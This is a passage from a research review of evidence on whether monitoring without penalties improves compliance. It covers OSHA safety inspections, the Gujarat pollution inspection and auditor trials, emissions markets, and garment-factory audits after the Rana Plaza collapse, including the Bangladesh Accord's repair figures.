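The effect of inspections with penalties has also varied over time. In *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries, 1979–1998*, Gray and Mendeloff (2005) estimated that an inspection with a penalty reduced injuries that caused lost work time by 19 percent in 1979–85, 11 percent in 1987–91 and a statistically insignificant 1 percent in 1992–98. They could not fully explain the decline. Across the whole period, inspections with penalties reduced injuries more than those without. If Haviland and colleagues are right, the effect had recovered by the early 2000s. OSHA fined firms throughout, so something other than the existence of a fine must also matter.

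### Random inspections in California

One study from California seems to contradict this research. The state agency chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random, and *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar firms that the agency had not chosen. Levine told a US House committee that the inspected firms had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs. There was some evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years.

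The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than employers' injury logs. Inspectors often tell employers to keep better logs, so a firm's log can show more injuries after an inspection even when the workplace has become safer.

The study is a little weaker than a true randomised trial because the researchers knew which firms the agency had chosen at random but not the list it had chosen from, so they had to pick comparison firms themselves, by industry, region and size. CLEAR's *Research Synthesis*, a review of 27 OSHA studies by the US Labor Department's evidence clearinghouse, rates the study's causal evidence as moderate. No study in the review was rated high, and this was the only one rated moderate that CLEAR also considered strongly relevant to current policy.

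The California result does not establish that inspections work without penalties, because the 9.4 percent fall in injuries is an average across all 409 inspected firms, whether or not they were fined. The average would be the same if every inspection reduced injuries by 9.4 percent, or if half of the firms were fined and had 18.8 percent fewer injuries while the other half were not fined and did not change. The second possibility is compatible with the results from Pennsylvania.

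Levine suggests that firms may have improved because they fixed the cited faults, learned something useful from the inspector, or became more aware of safety through the visit. Only the last two could work without a required fix, and the study doesn't separate them from the first. A larger trial has the same limit. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a study of 13,251 establishments that entered an OSHA inspection lottery between 2001 and 2010. The study compares establishments that were chosen with those that were not, regardless of what followed the inspection.

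### How good the evidence is

Other reviewers are much less confident than Tompa and colleagues. *Inspections to prevent occupational diseases and injuries* (2013), a review of 23 studies by Cochrane, an international network that reviews health research, rated the evidence as low to very low in quality. It concludes that inspections probably reduce injuries in the long term but not in the short term, and that the effect of fines is uncertain. In two randomised trials covering 1,414 workplaces in total, inspections made no clear difference after a year. The review found no usable studies of warnings, prosecutions or closures. Workers in the interview studies supported enforcement but doubted that it worked, because inspections are rare and employers can fix faults temporarily to mislead the inspector.

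The two reviews seem to disagree mainly about how to grade evidence. Tompa and colleagues give weight to several decent studies with similar findings. Cochrane marks down studies without random assignment, even when their findings agree, because they may all share the same bias. Cochrane's caution is more appropriate for comparing fined and unfined firms, because those studies probably do share a bias. CLEAR points out that penalised firms are likely to have had more hazards, or worse ones, than unpenalised firms, and it rates the causal evidence in the Pennsylvania study as low for this reason.

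Newer research has not settled the matter. In *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health*, Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026) pooled 12 studies and found a 25 percent lower risk of injury in inspected workplaces (confidence interval 3 to 43 percent). The studies' results differed so much that the average means little, and the researchers did not assess the studies for bias. At least three of the 12 counted only inspections with penalties, so the pooled figure partly reflects the effect of penalties. Two studies published since 2017 gave a smaller combined reduction of 11 percent, close to the Californian figure.

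Schubert and colleagues also describe a US study of companies with violations in one state. These companies later committed fewer violations in that state but more in others. If this is common, a fall in repeat violations at the inspected site will overstate how much the company as a whole has improved.

### What "without a penalty" means

An OSHA inspection can end without a penalty for quite different reasons, so comparing fined and unfined firms may not show how monitoring works with and without consequences.

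| What the inspector finds | Must the employer correct it? | Is there a fine? | How a study would classify the inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | Nothing to correct | No | Without penalty |
| Only "other than serious" violations | Yes, by a set date | Often not | Usually without penalty |
| A serious violation | Yes, by a set date | Yes | With penalty |

In the first row, the inspector reported no fault, so the firm had no reported fault to fix to become safer. In the second row, the firm paid no penalty but still had to correct the fault, because under OSHA's rules employers must correct every fault they are cited for. Neither case matches the dye works, which had chromium in its water but was not ordered to install a filter.

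Differences in what inspectors find could explain the whole gap between fined and unfined firms, even if fines had no effect. Suppose that only correcting serious faults prevents injuries. A hundred plants fined for serious faults have a total of 1,000 injuries a year before the inspection and 800 after fixing them. Another hundred plants, where the inspector finds nothing wrong and issues no fine, have 600 a year both before and after. A researcher would record a 20 percent reduction after inspections with penalties and none after inspections without, and might credit the fines.

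Mendeloff and Gray (2005) report in *Inside the Black Box* that whether OSHA imposed a penalty was very highly correlated with whether it cited a serious violation. Their results were very similar when they used serious violations in place of penalties in their analysis. The available studies therefore can't separate the effect of paying a fine from the effect of having a serious violation and being made to correct it.

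The same paper does contain evidence that something besides the required fixes reduced injuries. Mendeloff and Gray examined which kinds of injury declined in plants with fewer than 250 workers between 1992 and 1998. If firms only corrected the cited faults, the injuries covered by OSHA's standards should have fallen the most. But injuries from lifting and other exertion, for which OSHA has no formal standard, fell by about 10 percent over the four years after an inspection with a penalty. Injuries from getting caught in equipment, which many standards cover, did not change significantly.

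Mendeloff and Gray think that the inspection made managers pay more attention to safety in general. Either a fine or the news that the plant has a dangerous fault might have this effect, but only the second explanation would apply to monitoring alone. Another possible explanation is that employers kept some injuries out of the count. The study counted only injuries that kept people off work, so an employer could exclude an injury by giving the worker light duties. This may be easier to do for strained backs than for crushed hands.

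Citations for missing protective equipment had a more direct effect. After such a citation, eye abrasions fell by about 24 percent over four years, as expected if workers had started wearing goggles. This fits the idea that correcting the fault prevents the injury, although these plants will usually have paid fines too.

Schubert and colleagues cite two studies that come closer to isolating the effect of a required fix. In both, inspections that ended with an order improved safety more than inspections without one. Inspectors presumably issue orders where they find more problems, so the same bias may affect this comparison. Schubert and colleagues also suggest that some firms would act on a letter alone, and only those that ignore it need an order or a fine.

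Consultations, in which officials visit to advise the employer, may be the closest thing to monitoring alone. Tompa and colleagues found no evidence that consultations reduced injuries, though Tompa wants more research on whether fuller programmes would do better. But two studies in the review by Schubert and colleagues found that adding a consultation for managers to an ordinary inspection led firms to adopt more safety measures. Advice may help after an inspection but do little by itself.

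### Press releases about violators

OSHA can also make a violation more damaging to an employer by publicising it. In May 2009, its headquarters told all regional offices to issue a press release whenever the fines from an inspection reached $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the others. The releases listed the violations and fines, and went to local newspapers and trade publications. This policy increases the publicity loss (R) in the deterrence formula.

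In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) measured the effect of the press releases by comparing what happened near facilities just above and just below the cutoff. A facility with fines of $41,000 is probably much like one with fines of $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. OSHA had not made the cutoff public, so employers had no reason to aim for a total just below it.

In the 2017 draft, a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at other facilities in the same sector within five kilometres, a fall of 73 percent. Johnson cites an earlier estimate that an inspection leads to 28 to 48 percent fewer violations at later inspections of the same facility. Inspections triggered by serious accidents also became less common nearby, so safety improved as well as recorded compliance. In the published version, Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the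 effect of one release. The draft's figure was at least 40, which suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the method of calculation.

Johnson found that firms near a publicised violator improved only where labour unions were strong, whether or not the facility itself had a union. If firms had improved because they learned that OSHA was active in the area, they should have improved everywhere. More likely, employers feared that their own workers would use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay, which workers had the power to do only where unions were strong.

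The study is weaker evidence on whether publicity can replace sanctions. Every facility named in a press release had also received a large fine and an order to correct its faults, as had the facilities just below the cutoff. Johnson therefore measured the effect of adding publicity to heavy enforcement, and a report of a violation that led to no fine or order might deter neighbouring facilities much less. The main results also concern general deterrence, so they do not show whether the named firm broke the rules again.

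The effect may not last either. The American Economic Association warns in its research summary that press releases could become less effective as unions decline and local newspapers struggle. Johnson thinks social media might have some of the same effect, since employees at large companies already use it to publicise bad practices, but regards this as a question for future research.

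## Pollution inspections and audits of factories

In the workplace safety studies, inspectors decided which firms to fine, so researchers could not separate the effect of a fine from the effect of having a serious fault. Two randomised trials in the Indian state of Gujarat avoid part of this problem. In the first, the state inspected some factories much more often but kept its penalties the same. In the second, which covered some of the same factories, researchers changed how private auditors were chosen and paid so that they no longer gained by reporting false pollution figures. Independent teams measured pollution from the factories' pipes and chimneys, so the results don't depend on how many violations inspectors recorded.

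### More inspections with the same penalties

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates more than 20,000 plants. The law limits the concentration of each pollutant a plant may release. It also lets the board order a plant to install equipment, require a bond against future violations, or close the plant by having its water and electricity cut off. But the board was short of staff, and in the year before the trial it inspected highly polluting plants about half as often as the rules required.

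From 2009 to 2011 the board increased inspections at a random half of 960 small and medium-sized plants with high pollution potential (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). Nearly half of the 960 were in textiles, and about 15 percent made chemicals, mainly dyes and their ingredients. The board rehired retired scientists to staff extra inspection teams, and each morning a team received a random list of plants to visit. The team's reports went to the same officials who handled all other inspection reports. Those officials did not know which reports came from the extra inspections, according to the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018).

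The extra inspections had large effects on the early steps of enforcement, but not on the costly ones.

| Step | Effect of the extra inspections over about two years | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections per plant per year | Up from 1.40 to 3.24 | Yes |
| Plants with at least one pollution reading | Up 21 percentage points, from 38% | Yes |
| Citations per plant | Up 0.20, more than double | Yes |
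| Warnings of closure per plant | Up 0.08 | Yes |
| Closure orders per plant | Up 0.04 | No |
| Orders to install equipment, and utility disconnections | Up very slightly | No |
| Pollution equipment that plants installed | No clear difference | No |

In the first year, the board found roughly twice as many plants above the legal limit in the group with extra inspections as in the comparison group. But it found almost the same number of plants at more than five times the limit, with 35 in the group with extra inspections and 33 in the comparison group.

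### How much pollution changed

Between April and July 2011, independent agencies, mainly the engineering departments of local universities, measured emissions at the plants. The board had told the plants that it would not use the results for enforcement. In the comparison group, 61 percent of readings were within the limit. The share was 3.6 percentage points higher among plants given extra inspections (p = 0.087, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about 9 percent of the time). Their average pollution was 0.105 standard deviations lower, a difference that could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), the published version of the study, also concludes that the plants "only slightly increased compliance".

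Compliance rose with little change in average pollution because most of the improvement came from plants just above the limit. A dye works that cuts its chromium from 5 percent over the limit to 5 percent under it becomes compliant but hardly changes the average. Plants far above the limit could have brought the average down, but they didn't respond.

Extra inspections may have reduced average pollution in the trial. Going by the reported standard error, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.27 standard deviations to a small rise. The plants were also only vaguely aware of the increase in inspections, because the board never told them about it. When researchers later asked about 2010, managers in the group given extra inspections recalled 0.71 more inspections than managers in the comparison group, less than half of the real difference. A publicly announced increase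 might have deterred the plants more.

The inspections were also a weak kind of monitoring because board teams often visited a plant without taking a sample. Inspectors can't find chromium in a dye works' water without testing it. Even in the group with extra inspections, about four in ten plants had no pollution reading in nearly two years.

### Why a plant could ignore an inspection

To explain the results, Duflo and colleagues modelled each inspection as the first move in a game between the board and the plant. They reconstructed 7,423 of these games from the board's reports, letters and orders and the plants' replies.

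After the inspection, the board can inspect again, warn the plant, punish it, or accept that it is compliant for now, which ends the game. Unless the board accepts, the plant either complies by installing equipment or ignores the board, and then the board moves again. A warning by itself costs the plant nothing. A punishment usually means closure, with a median length of 24 days.

In 87 percent of games, the board ended the game by accepting after a single inspection. At its first decision after an inspection, it warned the plant 9.5 percent of the time and punished it 2.2 percent of the time. When the board persisted, its chance of punishing the plant rose to 18 percent by the ninth round, and the plant's chance of complying rose from 0.4 percent in the second round to 17.5 percent in the tenth. Selection explains some of these increases, since the plants still in the game after ten rounds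 are the ones the board was most determined to pursue.

One case from the supplement shows the pattern. The board inspected a plant in September 2008, and the plant did nothing. In January 2009 the board ordered it to close, and 16 days later the plant installed pollution equipment. The board inspected twice more, and the plant again did nothing. In May the board issued a second closure order, and the plant changed its production process within eight days. The board lifted the order in June, after one more inspection and a further change to the process.

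The researchers had data on what equipment cost (about $17,000 on average) but not on the profit a plant lost when it was closed. They inferred that loss from how readily plants bought equipment to avoid punishment, and their estimate was roughly $40,000 in the simplest version of the 2014 model. This may be too high, since their own rough check, based on sales and the length of closures, gives about $20,000.

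A penalty of either size is worth avoiding if it is likely, but at the start of a game it was unlikely. If the first inspection found a dye works polluting at more than five times the limit, the plant's expected future costs from the whole process were about $6,240, including any equipment it might eventually buy. If the inspector took no reading, they were $1,160. Both amounts are well below the price of the equipment, so a plant with average costs did better to wait and see whether the board came back. This matches the deterrence formula, in which a large fine deters little if a finding seldom leads to it.

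The board mostly reserved its penalties for extreme polluters. Later in the board's dealings with a factory, a pollution reading above five times the limit raised the chance of punishment to 31 percent, from 14.5 percent with no reading. The estimated cost of each penalty was about the same at every level of pollution, so extreme polluters faced higher expected costs mainly because the board punished them more often.

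In the supplement's figures, officials were 15 to 17 percentage points more likely to drop a case after a warning than after a further inspection. The 2014 paper suggests that a warning may signal to a plant that it doesn't need to comply. The extra inspections produced many more warnings and citations, so some managers may have learned that polluting at twice the limit leads only to a letter.

### Poor targeting or weak follow-up

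The trial both increased the number of inspections and took away the board's freedom to choose where the additional ones went. When the board chooses, it concentrates inspections on the plants it expects to be dirtiest. Those plants may get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants get less than one.

In the 2018 version, Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak results to poor targeting. Random inspections went mostly to plants that were compliant or slightly over the limit, and the board already knew about most of the extreme cases. In their simulations, inspections of plants chosen by the board reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. *Replication Data for: The Value of Regulatory Discretion* states that the weak effects "are not due to a lack of sanctions", because the board often penalises extreme violators.

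Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had earlier put more weight on follow-up. In a preliminary analysis in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), they wrote that the inspections had a weak effect because "the threat of sanctions is still several steps removed from the inspection".

The two explanations are closely related. Random inspections were badly targeted only because the board rarely punished the kind of violation they found. If the board had closed every plant above the limit, finding a plant at twice the limit would have led to a closure, and random inspections would have mattered much more. The trial therefore supports the limited claim that finding more violations does little when they fall below the level at which the authority acts.

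The trial doesn't show that monitoring fails without follow-up. To test that, researchers would have to assign follow-up at random, for example by having the board pursue a random half of minor violations and drop the rest. In this trial, the board followed up in the same way in both groups. The supplement tests whether officials were more likely to close a case in one group than in the other, given the same pollution reading and history, and finds no sign that they were. The comparison group also faced enforcement. In the year before the study, the average plant received about 0.24 orders to install equipment and 0.075 closure orders.

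One result points slightly against the stronger claim. The plants that improved were just over the limit and had little reason to fear a penalty. An inspector's visit may have been enough to make managers switch on a treatment system they already owned. But the effect is small and uncertain, and it was no longer significant when the researchers accounted for a reminder letter that the board had sent to a random group of plants. The letter, which restated each plant's legal limits, had no significant effect.

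The targeting result depends more on the model than on the random assignment. The board added random inspections but never added the same number for officials to assign as they chose, so the threefold difference relies on an estimate of what would have happened if it had. Part of the gap could also come from diminishing returns, since the eighth visit to a plant probably achieves less than the first.

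### Auditors whom the factories paid

Gujarat's other trial examined audits by private firms. In 1995 farmers took the state government to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. In response, the High Court required the most polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, on top of the board's inspections. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the board.

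About 30 percent of plants in the trial sent no audit report in a given year, and most of these went unpunished, although the rules allowed their water and electricity to be cut off. Auditors who sent false reports could lose their licences. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board did not follow up on them. The board replied that the reports were too inaccurate to act on.

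An auditor who reported bad results risked losing the client. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit cost between 20,000 and 40,000 rupees (about $430 to $850), with textile plants near the top of the range. But factories said they could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, and those that reported a payment paid about 24,000 on average. At those prices, many auditors probably did not take all the required samples.

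To check the auditors' reports, the researchers had engineers from outside institutions repeat the measurements, usually within days of the auditor's visit. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of public policy, auditors under the old system reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit on particulates (soot and dust), while the true figure was 59 percent. Auditors reported readings just below the limit for nearly three-quarters of plants, but only 19 percent were actually in that range.

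The trial covered 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat and put 233 of them under new rules for two years. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, nearly double the usual price. Outside engineers rechecked a random fifth of the visits. In the second year the fee also depended on accuracy, with the most accurate third of auditors earning 52,500 rupees and the least accurate 35,000.

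False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent under the new rules, according to 3ie's 2019 brief *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. 3ie helped fund the trial, as did IGC, whose *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?* describes the new reports as statistically equal to the truth. That seems a little generous for particulates, because auditors under the new rules still reported 39 percent of readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent when the outside engineers repeated the measurements.

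In the 2014 analysis of both trials together, pollution was also 0.187 standard deviations lower at plants with the new audits, a statistically significant difference. Greenstone (2013) reports that the reduction was mostly in water pollutants and that the biggest polluters cut back far more than other plants. The researchers measured pollution about six months after the last audit visit, so plants had not simply cleaned up for the auditor.

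### Why honest audits reduced pollution

The new audit rules added no penalties for polluting, but existing penalties can deter more when the regulator has better information. Under the old system, a plant polluting at six times the limit could buy a report that put it just under the limit. An honest auditor would give the regulator the real figure, and the regulator often closed plants with readings in that range. A plant at twice the limit had less to worry about. This would explain why the biggest polluters improved most and why the share of plants within the limit did not rise.

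The inspection trial had the opposite result. Compliance rose slightly, but average pollution did not clearly fall. In the 2014 paper, Duflo and colleagues suggest that the board learned something new from the audits about extreme polluters, which it had often inspected but which no private firm had ever audited rigorously. Random inspections mostly identified minor violators. The audits also covered only plants with especially high pollution potential.

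The two trials compare thorough monitoring with superficial monitoring, as well as audits with inspections, and the difference in thoroughness may matter as much. An audit under the new rules meant three visits a year with measurements of the main pollutants, and someone might check the auditor's work. A board inspection often involved no measurement.

Cleaning up may also have been cheap for some plants. Many already had treatment equipment, and the researchers heard that plants had installed it under pressure from the board but weren't running it, because polluting cost them so little. If so, a small rise in the risk of a penalty could have made them switch it on. This evidence is anecdotal, but it also suggests a weakness in how the board enforced its orders. The board accepted the installer's invoice as evidence of compliance, and a fix required on those terms can leave a plant polluting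 as much as before.

Fear of penalties is still the most likely explanation for the fall in pollution, but the trial doesn't prove it. By the final survey, slightly more plants had closed under the old rules than under the new ones, so there was no obvious wave of closures after honest reports. Plants may have cut pollution before the board acted. Or managers may have learned from an accurate report how much they were polluting, although they could have measured that themselves at any time.

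The evidence for the audits is also weaker than the headline result suggests. At plants that had both the new audits and the extra inspections, the reductions in pollution largely disappeared. The researchers call this puzzling. They suggest that the board may learn nothing new from an audit of a plant it has just inspected. That would explain why the combined reduction was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects, but not why it largely disappeared. The confidence interval for inspections also includes a reduction as large as the one from audits, so we can't conclude from the data that audits work better.

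### What the board adopted

The board's leadership approved the new audit rules in 2012, and they took effect in January 2015, after the High Court agreed. Since then, the board has assigned auditors at random and fixed their fees. But according to 3ie, as of 2019 the board had not introduced the rechecks at factories, and its officials only reviewed the reports on paper. A former official said the board had adopted the feasible suggestions and left the rest for later.

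The trial tested all the changes together, so it can't show whether the remaining ones work alone. There is reason to doubt it, because auditors who are randomly assigned and paid a fixed fee gain nothing by pleasing the factory but can still save money by not taking samples. Rechecks make that risky. Without them, the board may have replaced biased reports with careless ones.

Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme but kept their existing rules, which in 2019 required firms only to certify their own compliance once a year.

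### Inspections in the United States

American studies are more favourable to inspections. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Magat and Viscusi (1990) and by Hanna and Oliva (2010) in which inspections significantly reduced pollution. None of the American studies they discuss assigned inspections at random, and dirtier plants were more likely to be inspected, which could bias the results in either direction.

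The American estimates measure the effect of inspections backed by fines and orders to invest, so even if they are right, they don't conflict with the estimates from Gujarat. Gujarat had strong penalties too, but the board rarely used them for the violations that the extra inspections found.

### Continuous monitors and a price on emissions

In simulations, Duflo and colleagues found that technology that gave the board better information about emissions would greatly reduce pollution. A later trial near Surat tested a similar idea at about 350 plants that burned solid fuel. The plants installed continuous monitors, which measure the particulates leaving a chimney and send live readings to the regulator, and the order in which plants got them was random. IGC's *Building environmental regulation that enables growth* reports that the monitors had no short-term effect on emissions.

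This is better evidence on monitoring alone than the inspection trial, because the monitors measured pollution constantly and the plants knew they were there. It also suggests caution about the simulations, which assume that the regulator uses its new information much as it used the old. A board that has always relied on inspection reports may not know how to use live data, or may doubt that a court would accept it.

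The next trial added a financial consequence to monitoring. Of 344 plants in Surat that already had continuous monitors, researchers randomly chose half to join a market in emissions permits. The regulator caps total emissions in such a market, and each plant must hold enough permits to cover its own. Plants have to buy permits if they pollute more and can sell spare ones if they pollute less. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the plants in the market cut their emissions by 20 to 30 percent relative to the others.

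Both groups had monitors, so the monitors alone can't explain the difference. Under the old rules, a bad reading led to a penalty only if an official pursued it. In the market, every extra kilogram of emissions has a price, even at plants that the board would never have bothered to close. The market also capped total emissions, whereas the old rules limited concentrations, and it let plants choose the cheapest way to clean up. Some of the reduction may come from those features.

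*Can pollution markets work?*, a Down To Earth article about the study, reports that the market also cut the cost of reducing pollution and improved compliance with the rules. The study appeared in an economics journal in May 2025. The board is now extending the market to other heavily polluted parts of Gujarat.

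## Garment factory audits and the Bangladesh Accord

A clothing brand can stop placing orders with a factory, but it can't fine the factory or cut off its electricity, as the pollution board in Gujarat could. Since the late 1990s, many large brands have promised to use their buying power to enforce codes of conduct on pay, working hours and safety at the factories that supply them. They check compliance through *social audits*, in which an inspector, usually from a private company, visits a factory and compares conditions there with the code.

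### How a brand audits a supplier

The audits commissioned by Loblaw, Canada's largest retailer, are unusually well documented because an Ontario court examined them after a disaster. Doorey (2025), who criticises the court's ruling, describes them from the court record in *Lost in Translation*. Loblaw sold clothes under the name Joe Fresh. Its contracts with suppliers included a code that required them and their subcontractors to obey local law and keep a safe workplace.

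In 2011 Loblaw hired Bureau Veritas, a French inspection company, to carry out "basic" social audits. These checked each factory against the code, local employment and safety law, and industry standards. The factory paid $1,200 for each audit. In Gujarat the factory had also chosen the auditor, but here Loblaw chose both the auditor and the kind of audit.

The auditor listed the violations, graded them by risk and reported to Loblaw. The code allowed Loblaw to take "appropriate remedial action", which could include cancelling orders, but nothing obliged it to act. A brand also has reason not to cancel orders, since it would have to find another factory to make the clothes. The sanction (F in the deterrence formula) can be very large because a factory may depend on one customer, but the chance that a finding leads to that sanction (s) is up to the brand.

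### Nike's suppliers

In *Does monitoring improve labor standards?*, Locke, Qin and Brause (2007) studied audits of more than 800 Nike suppliers in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005. They concluded that monitoring alone produced only limited results, despite considerable effort by Nike. Conditions seemed to improve much more where suppliers also got help scheduling their work and improving quality and efficiency.

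Overtime is an example of why such help might matter. Suppose a brand changes an order three weeks before the shipping date and the factory has no spare capacity. An auditor can record the 70-hour weeks that follow, and the manager may agree that they break the code. But the long weeks will recur unless the factory plans its work differently or the brand stops making late changes.

The study is weaker evidence of how audits compare with no audits, because every factory in the data had been audited. Nike also probably did not choose suppliers for extra help at random, and well-run factories may have been more willing to accept it.

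*Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017), a later study of Nike's clothing suppliers, has a stronger design. It followed more than 300 factories in 11 developing countries while Nike promoted lean manufacturing, a way of organising production to reduce waste and delay. It compared changes over time at factories that adopted the method with changes at the others. Adoption was associated with a 15-percentage-point fall in noncompliance with labour standards, mainly those on wages and hours, but had no effect on health and safety.

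Better planning can remove the cause of excessive overtime, but some safety faults, such as a missing fire door, take money and an engineer to fix. A factory gains little from fixing them unless there is a fire.

### What the audits of Rana Plaza covered

Rana Plaza, near Dhaka in Bangladesh, was a block of shops and offices built in 2006 on a former pond, without proper approvals. The owners added floors, and the structure was too weak for the generators and machinery of the garment factories that moved in. On 23 April 2013, cracks appeared in the columns and officials ordered everyone out. Factory managers sent their workers back in, and the building collapsed the next morning. The collapse killed at least 1,138 people, according to the International Accord's *13 Years after Rana Plaza* (2026).

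One of the tenants was New Wave, which employed more than 1,600 people there and did about half of its work for Loblaw. Bureau Veritas audited New Wave in 2011 and found 21 violations of Loblaw's code and local law, including breaches of rules on safety, working hours and pay. It reported nine more in 2012. According to Doorey, the court found that neither Loblaw nor Bureau Veritas had followed up to see whether the factory corrected them.

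The fall from 21 violations to nine is not clear evidence of progress, because the second count may have left out old faults that were still there. At least one violation recurred, since both audits recorded that the factory licence was missing. Bureau Veritas put this violation in its second-highest risk category. New Wave's main customer had a written record of the repeat violation, and the orders continued.

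It is unclear whether a required fix would have saved anyone. New Wave had broken the rule that a factory must display its building permit. If Loblaw had insisted on a valid permit by a set date, New Wave would have had trouble producing one, because Rana Plaza was not zoned for garment production. It might have had to move, but it might also have obtained a false permit, which a brand checking only the paperwork would have accepted.

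The audits did not cover the structural fault that killed people. Bureau Veritas offered, for another $2,000, an audit that included the building's construction and strength, but Loblaw chose the cheaper one. The 2011 report still recorded that a seventh storey was under construction and included photographs of the illegal floors. After the collapse, Loblaw's chairman told shareholders that the reports had shown no sign of a problem, but that the audits did not cover structural integrity. Loblaw had already changed auditors, and the new firm's first visit to New Wave was due on the day the building fell.

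Critics accuse a second auditor of missing faults. In June 2012 the Indian affiliate of TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, audited another tenant, Phantom Apparel. Survivors and campaign groups later complained to the German government office that handles disputes under international guidelines for multinational companies. According to OECD Watch, they alleged that the audit had failed to report child labour and forced overtime, and had described the building's construction quality as good.

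ECCHR, one of the complainants, accepts in *More for show than safety* that checking the structure may not have been part of TÜV's task. Mediation ended in 2018 without agreement because, according to the OECD's summary, the two sides' views of social audits were too far apart. The allegations therefore remain unproven. The German office recommended talks on issues including whether factory owners should pay for their own audits.

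Victims of the collapse also sued Loblaw and Bureau Veritas in Ontario. A judge dismissed the case in 2017, and the appeal court upheld the dismissal in December 2018, according to *Court of Appeal Affirms Decision to Dismiss the Rana Plaza Class Action* by Bennett Jones, the law firm that represented Bureau Veritas. The appeal court accepted that an auditor might owe workers a duty of care, but only within the limits of what it had agreed to inspect. Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party* reports that Bureau Veritas had not agreed to inspect the structure. A narrow audit costs less and, on this reasoning, also exposes the auditor to less liability.

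### A contract that required repairs

Unions and campaigners had been asking brands for a building-safety agreement since 2010, and they got one within weeks of the Rana Plaza collapse. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh began in May 2013 as a five-year contract between clothing brands and trade unions. *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2020), by WSR Network, an advocacy group that supports such agreements, counts 43 companies and 10 unions among the first signatories. Loblaw was one of the companies.

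Under the contract, independent engineers inspected each supplier's building for fire, electrical and structural hazards. The programme published their reports and a *corrective action plan* that gave a date for each repair. Brands had to require their suppliers to carry out the repairs. They also had to ensure that enough money was available, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*. If a factory closed for repairs, the brands and the factory had to compensate its workers, as Clean Clothes Campaign's *The Accord on Safety* explains.

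A brand had to warn suppliers that refused to take part and stop buying from any that still refused. If a brand broke its own promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration.

The last rule addresses a weakness of ordinary social audits. Loblaw could have made New Wave fix its faults, but nobody could force Loblaw to do so. The Accord made this a duty for brands and gave the unions a way to enforce it. The sanction also became harder to escape, because a factory that refused the Accord's repairs stood to lose all the brands that had signed, 220 by July 2015, while one that ignored a single brand's audit could look for another customer.

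### How many faults factories have corrected

Successor agreements have kept the programme going. In June 2020 the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council took over the Accord's staff and inspections in Bangladesh, according to the International Accord, which now runs the wider agreement. The council's *RSC Monthly Report November 2025* (2026) describes it as a private initiative of the Bangladeshi industry, global brands and trade unions. The brands' duties now come from the Bangladesh Safety Agreement, a binding addition to an international accord signed in 2023.

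At the end of June 2026 the programme covered 1,773 factories, with these results in the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026):

| Type of fault | Findings | Inspectors have verified the correction | Verified, or reported by the factory as ready to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fire, electrical and structural faults | 156,325 | 81% | 88% |
| Escape routes | 25,559 | 75% | 89% |
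| Fire alarms and detection | 3,324 | 55% | 66% |
| Fire suppression, such as sprinklers | 2,896 | 52% | 63% |
| Strengthening the structure | 12,428 | 74% | 79% |
| Boilers | 23,871 | 13% | 73% |

Factories have corrected most of the faults, a far larger share than anyone can document for the 30 violations at New Wave. But the overall rate of 81 percent is high in large part because inspectors have verified 92 percent of electrical faults as corrected. Work on fire alarms and sprinklers, which matter greatly in a crowded building with several floors, is only a little over half done 13 years after the programme began. Nearly 19,000 faults remain that the factories don't claim to have corrected.

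The overall rate also leaves out boilers, and including them would lower it to about 72 percent. Inspectors are responsible for much of the delay with boilers. Factories have reported most of the work as finished, but the RMG Sustainability Council began regular follow-up boiler visits only in June 2025. The verified share of boiler work rose from 7 percent in March 2026, according to the council's figures, to 13 percent in June.

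The most dangerous boilers are an exception. Inspectors found critical defects in 641 boilers, which may have to be corrected before the boiler can run again. By June, 51 percent of these boilers had been repaired, 36 percent were shut down until repair and 13 percent had been shut down permanently. On these figures, none of the 641 was still running with its defect. A factory can keep operating when its sprinkler system is years overdue, but it cannot use a dangerous boiler until the repair is done.

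Progress over time is harder to measure. In an earlier progress report, summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*, factories had reported or inspectors had verified corrections for 81 percent of the faults from initial inspections. Only 107 factories had corrected all of those faults, and just 25 of them had no other faults left to fix. The nearest equivalent to the 81 percent figure for June 2026 is 87 percent. That suggests slow progress on the remaining faults, but the factories have changed since the earlier report, and the programme revised its calculation method in January 2026.

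Factories that leave the programme could make the rate look better than it is. The council reports on the factories now covered, so if a brand drops a supplier for refusing to install sprinklers, the missing sprinklers are no longer counted. The International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* gives a much larger total of 297,126 findings by September 2026, perhaps because it includes factories that have left.

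### Corrected faults and later violations

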